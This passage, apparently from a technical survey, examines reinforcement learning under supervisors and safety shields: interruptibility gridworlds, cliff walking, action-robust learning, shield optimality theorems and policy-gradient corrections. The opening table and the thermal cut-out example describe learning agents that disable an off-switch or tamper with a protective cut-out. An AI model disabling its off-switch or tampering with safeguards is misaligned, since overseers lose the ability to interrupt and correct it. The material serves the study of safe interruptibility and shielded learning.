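| Learner | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed actions | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

Every algorithm that left the switch alone drank the whisky, and every algorithm that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

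Langlois and Everitt changed both grids, and the changes affect how far the results generalise. They shrank Whisky-Gold from six by three cells to four by two to make learning easier. Random steps lose the agent little reward on such a small grid, so they biased those steps away from the goal. A drunken random step goes left 40% of the time, down 40%, right 10% and up 10%. The experiment therefore shows what the algorithms do when drinking loses the agent more reward than it gains. If the loss were smaller than the reward of 5 for drinking, the learners that count the damage would be right to drink too.

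In Off-Switch, Langlois and Everitt added the cell that shows whether an interruption has begun and also used a fixed step size of 0.1. With the shrinking step size that the convergence theorem requires, the agent was extremely slow to learn how much reward it loses in a lasting interruption. As a rough calculation, losing 1 per step forever at a discount factor of 0.99 has a value of −100. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step size on the $N$th update is $1/N$, the estimate is only about −15 after ten million updates. With a step size of 0.1, it comes within 1 of −100 after fewer than 5,000 updates.

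The amount of training is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 100 million steps and 15 runs per algorithm, while the appendix gives 10 million steps and 10 runs. Langlois's published commands also use 10 runs. The appendix also reports that all 10 final policies of each algorithm behaved alike, so the number of runs hardly matters for most of the table. The least certain entry is Virtual Sarsa on Off-Switch, where the result could depend on when training stopped because of fluctuations during training.

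The Sarsa agent of Leike and colleagues avoided the whisky, while Virtual Sarsa drank it, although both take the next action for the update from the agent's own policy. The results differ because the two grids add the whisky's random actions at different points. In the original grid, whisky raises the agent's own exploration rate, so the random actions are part of its policy and Sarsa takes them into account. In the smaller grid, the environment mixes in random actions after the agent has supplied its policy, so Virtual Sarsa never includes them in its updates.

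### Walking along a cliff

Exploration can be dangerous even without whisky to make the agent act more randomly. Sutton and Barto's textbook section *Q-learning* describes an agent that has to cross a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent acts at random 10% of the time.

Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the cliff edge, and occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge and earns more reward during training. The learner acts randomly 10% of the time, and one in four random actions beside the cliff goes over the edge, so each step there carries a 2.5% risk of falling, and ten steps carry a 22% risk. Q-learning's estimates leave this risk out.

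The better route depends on whether the noise will last. Sutton and Barto point out that if exploration gradually fades, both methods end up on the edge route. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same split between the two algorithms with 30% exploration, but notes that Q-learning agents are often trained with exploration and then evaluated without it, in which case Q-learning has learned the right route. An injury, unlike exploration noise, remains after training ends.

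An off-policy learner can be cautious too. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) tests G-learning, an off-policy method. Early in training, its target gives weight to all the next actions instead of only the best one, and the learner prefers routes far from the cliff.

A more exact approach is to build the noise into the environment, as the filtered decision process does with a shield. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, consider an agent that follows its own choice with probability $1-\alpha$ and some fixed policy $\pi_0$ with probability $\alpha$. They define a new Markov decision process whose rewards are

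$$R_\alpha(s,c) = (1-\alpha)\,R(s,c) + \alpha \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)$$

where $c$ is the chosen action, and they mix the transition probabilities in the same proportions. They prove that the best policy in this new process is the best one for an agent that keeps exploring. Q-learning on chosen actions can then find it.

The injury fits the same formula, with $\alpha = 0.9$ in the injured state and a $\pi_0$ that always turns back.

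Shani and colleagues also prove that reducing $\alpha$ afterwards never makes the learned policy worse. Once the noise stops, an agent that has learned to keep its distance from the cliff loses only the few extra steps of its detour. The guarantee does not extend to Gaussian noise, which scatters the executed action around the chosen one. Suppose two steering angles are good and the angle between them leads into a tree. With enough noise, aiming between them can be best because most of the scattered actions miss the tree, but an agent that has learned to do this will hit the tree if the noise stops.

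### Planning for the worst replacement

This method requires the designer to know what will replace the agent's actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, assume the worst instead. With probability $\alpha$, an adversary picks the executed action, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against the most harmful adversary:

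$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \, \min_{\bar\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

On the cliff with $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary would push the agent over the edge on 10% of the steps it takes beside the edge, compared with 2.5% for random exploration. An action-robust agent therefore has more reason than Sarsa to stay away from the edge.

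Tessler and colleagues also study a version in which the adversary shifts every action slightly, so that the environment receives $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. They compare the first version to a sudden push to a robot and the second to the robot being heavier than expected. The first always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, whereas in the second the agent may need to randomise.

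Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots together with an adversary, then tested the final policies without it on robots whose masses differed from those in training. The action-robust agents outperformed ordinary ones in most tasks, even when nothing disturbed them. In a pole-balancing task, however, the first version did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task at all, or that settings tuned on a one-legged hopping robot did not suit the pole.

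In another experiment, the agent acted undisturbed during training while still learning the robust objective. In the first version, the improvement disappeared, possibly because without disturbances the agent rarely visits the situations it has to learn to recover from.

Action-robust learning would not by itself prevent the jump. Suppose the agent plans for an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ everywhere but ignores its injury because it records executed actions. Running is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$ in both states, so the agent values jumping at 10.1 and still jumps. With a constant $\alpha$, the agent plans for some of its actions to be overridden but has no reason to avoid making overrides more frequent. Tessler and colleagues mention that $\alpha$ could depend on the state. Setting it to 0 for a healthy agent and 0.9 for an injured one would lower the value of jumping to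 2.9, but the designer would have to know in advance what the jump does.

### Recording damage and supervision differently

Langlois and Everitt propose a way for Q-learning to pass both tests. The designer treats a supervisor's override as an action modification and damage as part of the environment's transitions, so the learner records the executed action after an override and the chosen action when damage interferes. They predict that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would then avoid the whisky.

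We can try this on the bridge by putting back the supervisor, which stops nine runs in ten, and giving the agent both "jump" and "switch off". A jump now leads to the supervised bridge. The supervisor checks the agent's choice first, and the injury then affects whatever command reaches the body.

| Action Q-learning records | "Bridge" | "Switch off" | "Jump" | Choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
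| Executed | 10 | 9 | 11 | jump | 2.09 |
| Chosen | 6 | 9 | 2.5 | switch off | 9 |
| After the supervisor, before the injury | 10 | 9 | 2.9 | bridge | 1.9 |

Only the third learner leaves the supervisor on and avoids the injury. It also earns the least, because it keeps trying to run and the supervisor keeps stopping it.

The remedy depends on the order of events. Suppose the injury scrambles the agent's choice first and the supervisor then reacts to the result. Out of 100 attempts to run while injured, the injury spoils 90, which the agent records as "run, 1". The supervisor stops 9 of the other 10, which it records as "turn back, 1". The last attempt succeeds and becomes "run, 10". The estimate for running is then

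$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 1 \times 10}{91} \approx 1.1$$

instead of the 1.9 it would be without a supervisor. Walking is worth 1.5, so an injured agent now prefers to walk, although it would run if it ignored the supervisor completely. Moving the supervised attempts to another entry leaves too many failures among the records for "run".

The agent must also know when it is injured. If healthy and injured agents share one state at the bridge, jumping and walking up lead to the same estimated future, so jumping always looks better by 1. Recording the chosen action doesn't fix this.

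Langlois and Everitt note that the method also works only where an ordinary MDP can represent the modification. It can usually represent a broken motor, but not the compression of a neural network, because two networks that choose the same action can behave differently after rounding.

The designer therefore needs to list everything that can change an action, decide how to treat each cause, and log the command at each stage. Even then, a single device can belong in both categories. Suppose the agent can sprint to the bridge for an extra reward of 1, but sprinting overheats its motor. When the motor overheats, a thermal cut-out installed by an engineer changes nine in ten of the agent's later choices to "turn back". The agent can also disable the cut-out before sprinting, which reduces its reward by 0.5. The engineer wants the agent neither to overheat the motor nor to tamper with the cut-out,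 so it should approach at normal speed and run across the bridge for a reward of 10.

| Treatment of the cut-out | Normal approach | Sprint | Disable and sprint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (record the executed action) | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | sprint |
| Damage (record the chosen action) | 10 | 2.9 | 10.5 | disable and sprint |

Neither treatment produces the intended behaviour. The agent ignores the cut-out and overheats the motor if the engineer classes it as supervision, and removes the protection if the engineer classes it as damage. The cut-out is a form of supervision that the agent should leave alone, but it responds to a danger that the agent should avoid, and one recording rule cannot separate the two. A penalty of more than 1 for overheating would correct the first problem, and a penalty of more than 0.5 for tampering would correct the second, but only if the program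 that computes the reward can detect the overheating or tampering.

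## When training behind a shield preserves the best safe policy

In the cut-out example, Q-learning on chosen actions disabled the cut-out because it could. If neither the agent nor the designer will ever remove the shield, recording the chosen action works better. The agent then learns the best policy for the filtered decision process (environment and shield together). The designer instead wants the best of all the safe policies. Oh and colleagues prove that the two policies earn the same return if the shield blocks no more than it has to.

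### States with a way out

The designer first lists the failure states $\mathcal F$, such as collisions. The agent then has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose states $s_t$ satisfy

$$\Pr[\, s_t \notin \mathcal F \text{ for all } t\,] = 1$$

The probability of failure has to be exactly zero. A constrained MDP is less strict, because a cap on expected cost still permits rare failures.

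An agent has to plan ahead to stay out of $\mathcal F$, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a point moving along a line. The point must stay between −1 and 1, and it can speed up or brake at a rate of at most 1, so it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop from speed $v$. If it is at 0.5 and moving right at speed 1, full braking stops it exactly at the limit. If it is at 0.6 at the same speed, it is still within the limits but can't avoid overshooting. Zhang and colleagues drew 4,096 starting states at random from within the limits, with speeds up to 1, and failure was unavoidable from 350 of them. The stopping-distance formula predicts about one in twelve, or 341.

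The maximal safe set $\Omega^*$ contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the moving point, these are the states from which full braking still avoids failure. Solving the safety game for the water tank gives a set of the same kind. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of safe actions in $s$.

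A perfect shield $\phi$ meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad\quad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ whenever } a \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The first condition means only safe actions reach the environment. The second means the shield never changes an action that is already safe. Under these conditions, the designer can replace an unsafe action with any action in $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, such as full braking or the nearest safe action.

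### What the theorem claims

Oh and colleagues' main theorem makes three claims about an agent that trains behind a perfect shield.

First, training is safe. Every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, and every executed action leads to another state in $\Omega^*$, so the agent never fails, however badly it chooses.

The second is that learning still converges. An environment with a fixed shield inside it is still an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards and rules that don't change over time, so any algorithm that converges on all such MDPs converges on this one. The algorithm's usual side conditions, including coverage, must still hold. In the filtered decision process, coverage applies to the actions the agent chooses, so the agent has to keep choosing "run" even if the shield never lets it run.

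The third claim is about optimality, and its proof compares two Bellman equations. In the filtered decision process, the agent maximises over all actions, but each one passes through the shield. In the original problem, it maximises over safe actions only. For any table of state values $V$,

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal A} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a))} V(s') \Big\} \;=\; \max_{b \in \mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb E_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,b)} V(s') \Big\}$$

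The two sides are equal because the agent can get any safe action executed by choosing it, and can't get any unsafe action executed. Each equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values are the same in both problems. If the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered decision process, the policy and shield together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

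This last step applies to the policy and the shield together. The theorem guarantees nothing about the policy alone, so the same shield has to keep running after training (a later section covers what happens if it doesn't).

The premises are demanding. A perfect shield must exist and stay fixed during training. $\Omega^*$ must not be empty, which rules out any environment where every action carries some risk of eventual failure, however small. Oh and colleagues have in mind machines whose disturbances stay within known bounds, so that a careful enough controller can prevent failure completely.

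In return, the designer computes the shield once and can reuse it for any number of tasks, as long as the failure states and transition probabilities stay the same.

### Three shields on the bridge

Suppose running can bring down the old bridge, so running counts as unsafe, while walking and turning back are safe. The best safe plan is to go to the bridge and walk, for a return of 6. The table shows what Q-learning learns when it updates on chosen actions behind three shields that never miss an unsafe action.

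| Blocked | Substitute | "Run" | "Walk" | "Bridge" at Start | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | turn back | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| run | walk | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| run and walk | turn back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first two shields are perfect, and both preserve the 6. With the second, choosing "run" has the same result as choosing "walk", so the agent may settle on "run" and trigger an override in every episode. This doesn't reduce its reward while the shield is in place, so frequent overrides don't by themselves show that a shield is reducing reward.

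The third shield is safe but too strict. The agent's best option is now the bypass, which returns 4, and more training cannot recover the missing 2. Q-learning has worked correctly, because 4 is the best return in the filtered decision process.

A shield can also be too loose. Behind the original bridge supervisor, who misses one run in ten, the agent still learns to walk. But if the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it chooses "run" on one visit in 30 and actually runs on one visit in 300. If the supervisor let through more than five runs in nine, "run" would be worth more than 6 and the agent would choose it deliberately.

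A perfect shield has no gaps for the agent to exploit. Gaps that occur only in certain states are worse than random ones because the agent can seek out those states, as it did with the supervisor who couldn't see at night.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In both tasks, a small car with two driven wheels moves inside a square wall. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed target without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and fails if it crosses the wall.

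Computing $\Omega^*$ exactly becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions, and the car's observations have 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to keep the car safe, along with an estimate of how safe each situation is. They built two shields from these.

- The value-based shield looks up the safety estimate at each step and hands control to the safety network if the estimate is too low.
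- The rollout-based shield simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the safety network. It lets the action through if the simulated car comes almost to a standstill without failing, because a stationary car is certainly safe.

They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, behind each shield. They compared this with SAC without a shield, in episodes that ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

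| Method | Violations | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based shield | none | level with SAC | highest |
| SAC, value-based shield | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | level with SAC | level with SAC |
| SAC, no shield | second most on Goal, most on Circle | high | below the rollout-based shield |
| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower | very low |

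CPO learned more slowly than the others. When Oh and colleagues ran it until it converged, it caught up on Goal and matched unshielded SAC on Circle.

The violation counts cover only the driving policy's training. The safety network was trained beforehand for two million steps, 20 times as many as the driving policy had on Goal, and any crashes in that phase are not counted. Such crashes hardly matter in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal on a real car.

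Neither shield is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based shield lets some unsafe actions through. The rollout-based shield is safe, but it can block a safe action when the safety network fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better policy could. The theorem therefore covers the zero violations but doesn't imply that the returns are the best possible, and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks.

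On Circle, the shield must have helped SAC find a better policy. It can't have raised the best achievable return, because an unshielded car could have done anything the shielded car did. Oh and colleagues suggest that the shield removed unproductive attempts near the wall, which left more useful data. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the direct route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

### A case with a known answer

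The moving point allows a more precise test because its best safe controller is known. Zhang and colleagues gave it a reward that is highest at positions 2 and −2, outside the permitted region, so the best safe plan is to approach a limit and brake at the last moment. They trained policies behind several shields using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm.

| Shield | Average return | Safe episodes |
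|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, for reference | −219.37 | 100% |
| Exact | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learned | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned, but the policy trains without it | −230.45 | 97.5% |
| Simplified model, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified model, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact shield, PPO came within 0.03 of the best possible return, as the theorem predicts. The other rows give results for cases where a premise of the theorem fails.

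The simplified shield treats the point as able to change speed instantly. Engineers often use such models because the full dynamics are too complicated. Since the shield ignores braking distance, neither its strict nor its loose setting is right. The strict setting stops the point too early, which lowers the return by 22. The loose setting lets the point overshoot every time, which is how it beats the best safe controller.

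### Reports that shields cost performance

Oh and colleagues cite several earlier papers that report that hard safety limits during training reduce the performance a policy can reach. Others describe robots that keep attempting unsafe actions and jerk back and forth as the shield corrects them. Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that such losses are inevitable.

Some of the disagreement is about what to compare a shielded agent with. On the bridge, an agent behind a perfect shield earns 6 and an unsupervised agent earns 10. The theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy, which also earns 6. The gap of 4 is therefore due to the safety rule, and any other way of enforcing the rule would reduce the reward by the same amount. Lost reward is evidence against shields only if some safe policy earns more than the shielded agent.

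The jerking, by contrast, arises when the policy has never trained with the shield. An agent that learned on the unsupervised bridge always chooses to run, so a shield that substitutes "turn back" leaves it with a return of 1. On Circle, Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained behind their learned shield scored 19.20, whereas one that was given the shield only after training scored 8.96.

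Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found the same with four-legged robots that play a touchdown game against each other. For the matches, they added a shield to four kinds of policy that had trained without one. When both robots had the same task, the share of episodes without a safety violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points. When one robot attacked and the other defended, the shield lowered the win rate of three of the four policies. The best of them saw its win rate fall from 68% to 46% and became no safer. Wu and colleagues say that such policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the shield intervenes constantly and interferes with the task.

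If performance is still lost after training behind the shield, the loss needs another explanation. The shield may be too strict, like the one that also blocks walking, or the algorithm may fail to find the best policy in the filtered decision process. The theorem assumes that the algorithm converges, which neural networks don't guarantee. Some shields also deprive the learner of gradient information, as the next section explains.

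Zhang and colleagues' method also violates the assumption of a fixed shield, since their shield keeps changing while the policy trains. This seems to have done little harm. When they froze a finished shield and trained a new policy behind it, the returns were slightly lower than with the changing shield, at −221.09 on the moving point and 18.46 on Circle.

### When no safe action is left

A perfect shield is undefined outside $\Omega^*$, because no action there is safe. Real robots do end up in such states, for instance after a hard push. Zhang and colleagues designed FAITH to cover these states.

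FAITH measures harm with a function $h(s)$, which is positive when the robot is violating the safety rule and grows with the severity of the violation. A critic network estimates the worst harm that will ever occur if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The ideal version of this estimate satisfies

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a') \Big\}$$

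An action is safe if $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$. A second network acts as the shield and learns to minimise the squared change to the proposed action plus $\lambda$ times any predicted harm above a small safety margin. If a safe action exists, a large $\lambda$ pushes the network towards the nearest one. If none exists, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm. The policy learns only from the task reward.

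Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to an ideal version of this shield and state that the learned version has no guarantee. Safety depends heavily on $\lambda$. On the moving point, cutting the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to 0.01%.

The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. Falling over did not count as unsafe. In the walking task, the robot stayed out in 80.4% of episodes without a shield. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95% and kept 97% of the return. A shield based on a simplified model achieved 99.71% with almost the same return.

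In the second task, the robot also received a push at the start of each episode. FAITH kept 85.5% of episodes safe and the strictest simplified shield kept 84.5% safe, a difference of 38 episodes in 4,096 that could be chance. FAITH's return was 31% lower, because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers starts from which safety is possible. Some pushes may have left no safe option, and nobody has computed $\Omega^*$ for a humanoid. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical robot but reported no statistics.

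### Robots that compete

An opponent complicates the theorem because what is safe for one robot depends on what the other does. Wu and colleagues therefore call an action safe only if it keeps the robot in its safe set whatever the opponent does. In their touchdown game, a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

In a game, the best policy depends on the opponent's, so Wu and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. They prove that if both robots have perfect shields, an equilibrium of the shielded game is also an equilibrium of the original game when players are restricted to safe policies. Suppose a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect shield would allow every action of that policy, so the player could make the same gain in the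 shielded game, contradicting the assumption that the shielded game was in equilibrium.

The result does not cover opponents who take risks. A player who accepts a small chance of causing a collision might be able to exploit one who never does. Wu and colleagues tested this against opponents that included unshielded policies. The strongest opponent's win rate against their shield-trained policy was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, the margin was between 54 and 75 points.

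When both robots had the same task, policies trained behind the learned shield won 76.5% of games but broke a safety rule in 10% of episodes. That rose to 12% when one robot attacked and the other defended, so the shield was well short of perfect. In the same-task version, one comparison method was slightly safer, breaking a rule in 8.5% of episodes, but it won only 45% of games. Against a human opponent, the shielded robot succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences, compared with five and six for the next best method, though ten trials are too few to say much about differences of this size.

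Wu and colleagues leave open how far an imperfect shield can push the players from equilibrium.

### Preserving the unconstrained optimum

In the bridge example, the theorem preserves the policy worth 6, not the one worth 10. An earlier paper, *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023), gives a condition under which a supervised agent can still learn the policy worth 10. It considers supervisors whose decisions depend on how the agent reached its current state, so they can forbid an action after one route and allow the same action in the same state after another.

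Chen gives the example of a robot on a four-by-four grid that can't move right twice in a row, perhaps because of a motor fault. If it starts in the top left corner and moves right, it can't move right again from the second square. But if it reaches that square by going down, right and up, it can then move right. By choosing its route, the robot can try every action in every square, so it can still gather the data it needs to learn the optimal values of the unrestricted task.

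Now suppose the robot may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the robot can never move right there, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Chen proves that a supervisor of this kind preserves the unrestricted optimum exactly when, for every action in every non-goal state, some permitted route lets the learner take that action. This is a form of Q-learning's coverage condition that the designer can check before training, given a complete model of a deterministic environment. In the bridge example, only one route leads from Start to Bridge, so a rule of this kind either always allows running or never does.

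The two results suit different purposes. Chen's agent learns a policy that may break the rule once the supervisor is gone. That is fine if the rule existed only to protect a faulty motor during training, but if running can destroy the bridge, the designer wants the result of 6.

### When some harm is acceptable

Some safety rules permit a limited amount of harm. Suppose each run causes 1 unit of wear to the planks, and the designer accepts an expected 0.5 units per crossing. The best policy is to run half the time and walk the other half, for an average return of 8. A shield that blocks running reduces this to 6. A shield that tracks the remaining allowance within each episode would also block running, because a single run causes more than 0.5 units of wear.

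Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, use an example of this form to argue that a shield for expected costs should act on the agent's probabilities, not on single actions. Their method, ProSh, adds the remaining risk budget to the state. The agent proposes a probability for each action and a share of the risk to go with it. If the proposal would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring it back. Without discounting, the probability of the safest action is

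$$\lambda = \frac{t - x}{t - q}$$

where $t$ is the expected cost of the proposal, $x$ is the budget and $q$ is the cost of the safest action. An agent that always proposes to run has $t = 1$, so with $x = 0.5$ and $q = 0$ the shield replaces half its runs. If the replacement is "turn back", the agent averages 5.5, which is less than it would get by always walking. If it learns to propose running and walking equally often, the shield leaves the proposal alone and the agent gets 8. As with a perfect shield, the full return is available only to an agent that has adapted to the shield.

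ProSh has no model of the environment and learns the costs from experience with a critic network. If the critic's estimates are never off by more than $\Delta$, and the starting budget is achievable at all, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of 2, and an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10. The guarantee is therefore weak early in training, when the critic has seen little.

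Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield preserves the best policy within the budget, but their proof covers only deterministic environments. In random environments, an agent should save its risk budget for the outcomes where taking risks increases reward most, but ProSh divides the budget among the possible next states by a fixed formula. They suggest that a later version could learn how to divide it.

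ProSh was tested on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. On two tasks that limit a running robot's speed, it stayed within its cost budget of 10 throughout training. On two versions of Circle, it did so after a short initial period. On two versions of Goal, with a budget of 5, its average cost was near or below the limit, but individual runs could exceed it. It also earned less reward on Goal than CPO, which exceeded the limit. The only method that was safe on both Goal tasks earned almost no reward.

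## How replacement, projection and masking alter the learning signal

With a perfect shield, the best achievable return is the same whichever safe actions the shield substitutes. But a learner approaches that return through many small policy updates, and the size and direction of each depend on how the override works and how the algorithm records it. Two set-ups with the same best policy can therefore learn at different speeds, and one can get stuck where the other does not.

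### The policy gradient under a block

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the numbers $\theta$ that determine the policy, moving them in the direction that raises the average return $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. It has to estimate this gradient from sampled actions. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true gradient.

Take a single state and a supervisor whose response $K(a \mid c)$ depends only on the chosen action $c$. The average reward is

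$$J(\theta) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c) \sum_a K(a \mid c)\, R(a)$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta(c) = \pi_\theta(c)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(c)$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(c) \sum_a K(a \mid c)\, R(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(c) \,\right]$$

An unbiased estimate therefore multiplies the executed action's reward by the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability. In a longer task, the return from that step onwards takes the place of $R(a)$. The estimate is still unbiased because the filtered decision process is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the policy's choices, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies.

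An algorithm that uses the executed action's log-probability instead makes a different average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\right] = \sum_a \frac{\dot\pi(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\, R(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a)$$

The fraction compares how often the environment receives an action with how often the agent chooses it. Without a supervisor, the fraction is always 1 and the two formulas agree.

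Now suppose the bridge supervisor replaces every "run" with "turn back". The policy is a softmax, so each action has a score, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. With equal logits, each action has a probability of 1/3. The derivative of $\log \pi(c)$ is 2/3 with respect to the logit of $c$ and −1/3 with respect to each of the others. Choosing "run" earns 1 and contributes $1 \times (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, choosing "walk" contributes $6 \times (-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, and choosing "turn back" contributes $1 \times (-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. The first row below is the average of these three contributions.

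| Log-probability used | "Run" | "Walk" | "Turn back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | −5/9 | 10/9 | −5/9 |
| Executed action | −8/9 | 10/9 | −2/9 |

Choosing "run" and choosing "turn back" both earn a reward of 1, so the true gradient lowers them equally. The executed-action rule lowers "turn back" less, because it credits that action with the reward from every blocked run as well as the reward from choosing it.

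Here both rules raise "walk" and the agent would end up walking under either, but that is partly luck. Most policy-gradient algorithms subtract a baseline, usually the average return, from each reward to reduce noise. This changes the average update if the rule uses the executed action's log-probability, but not if it uses the chosen action's. Subtracting the average of 8/3 turns the second row into $(0, \tfrac{10}{9}, -\tfrac{10}{9})$, which leaves "run" unchanged.

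The original supervisor, who misses one run in ten, makes the bias more serious. Suppose the policy currently runs with probability 0.8, and walks or turns back with probability 0.1 each, for an average return of 2.22. The updates with that baseline are:

| Log-probability used | "Run" | "Walk" | "Turn back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | −0.26 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Executed action | 0.62 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

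The true gradient moves the policy towards walking. The executed-action rule attributes the occasional reward of 10 to "run", but attributes the outcomes of blocked runs to "turn back". If training continues with this rule, the policy ends up running every time, for an average reward of 1.9. If training starts from a uniform policy, the policy learns to walk under the same rule.

The derivation holds only if $K$ stays fixed when $\theta$ changes. In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor makes $K$ depend on $\theta$, so an update based only on the agent's own choices misses part of the effect of changing the policy.

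### Gradients through a projection

A second correct formula uses the gradient of $\log \dot\pi(a)$, the log-probability under the executed policy. At Bridge it again gives $(-\tfrac59, \tfrac{10}{9}, -\tfrac59)$. But it fails when a shield projects continuous actions. Suppose a policy draws torques from a normal distribution with mean 14 and standard deviation 2, and the shield limits them to 10. About 98% of the proposals become exactly 10, so the executed policy has a spike at 10 and no ordinary probability density.

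In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that the policy gradient can use the log-probability of the proposed action here too. The algorithm multiplies the gradient of that log-probability by the advantage of the executed action. To prove this works, they replace the hard limit with a smooth approximation that maps each proposed action to a distinct executed action. This mapping rescales the probability density by a factor that does not depend on $\theta$, so the factor drops out of the gradient. They then let the approximation approach the hard limit.

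Some algorithms use a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action with no log-probability. They ask the critic how the return would change if the action changed slightly, and then adjust $\theta$ to move the action that way. A projection adds a step to this chain, and Gros and colleagues derive the correction:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_a A(s,a) \,\right]$$

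Here $A$ is the advantage under the projected policy, evaluated at the executed action. The matrix $M$ describes how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. If no limit is active, $M$ is the identity. If the proposal lies beyond a flat limit, $M$ removes the component of the change perpendicular to the limit and keeps the component along it.

Leaving out $M$ can reverse the update. Suppose a robot's single parameter $\theta$ sets both its forward speed and the speed at which it drifts left. Its return is twice its forward speed, minus its drift speed, and the shield caps forward speed at 1. The best setting is $\theta = 1$, for a return of 1. At $\theta = 1.5$ the return is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, and the true gradient is −1 because a higher $\theta$ only adds drift. An algorithm that ignores the cap computes a gradient of $2 - 1 = 1$ and raises $\theta$ further.

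Gros and colleagues used the unbiased formula for random policies in their one simulation, of a small two-dimensional system. They did not run an uncorrected version for comparison, so the simulation doesn't show how much harm the bias does in practice.

### One result for many choices

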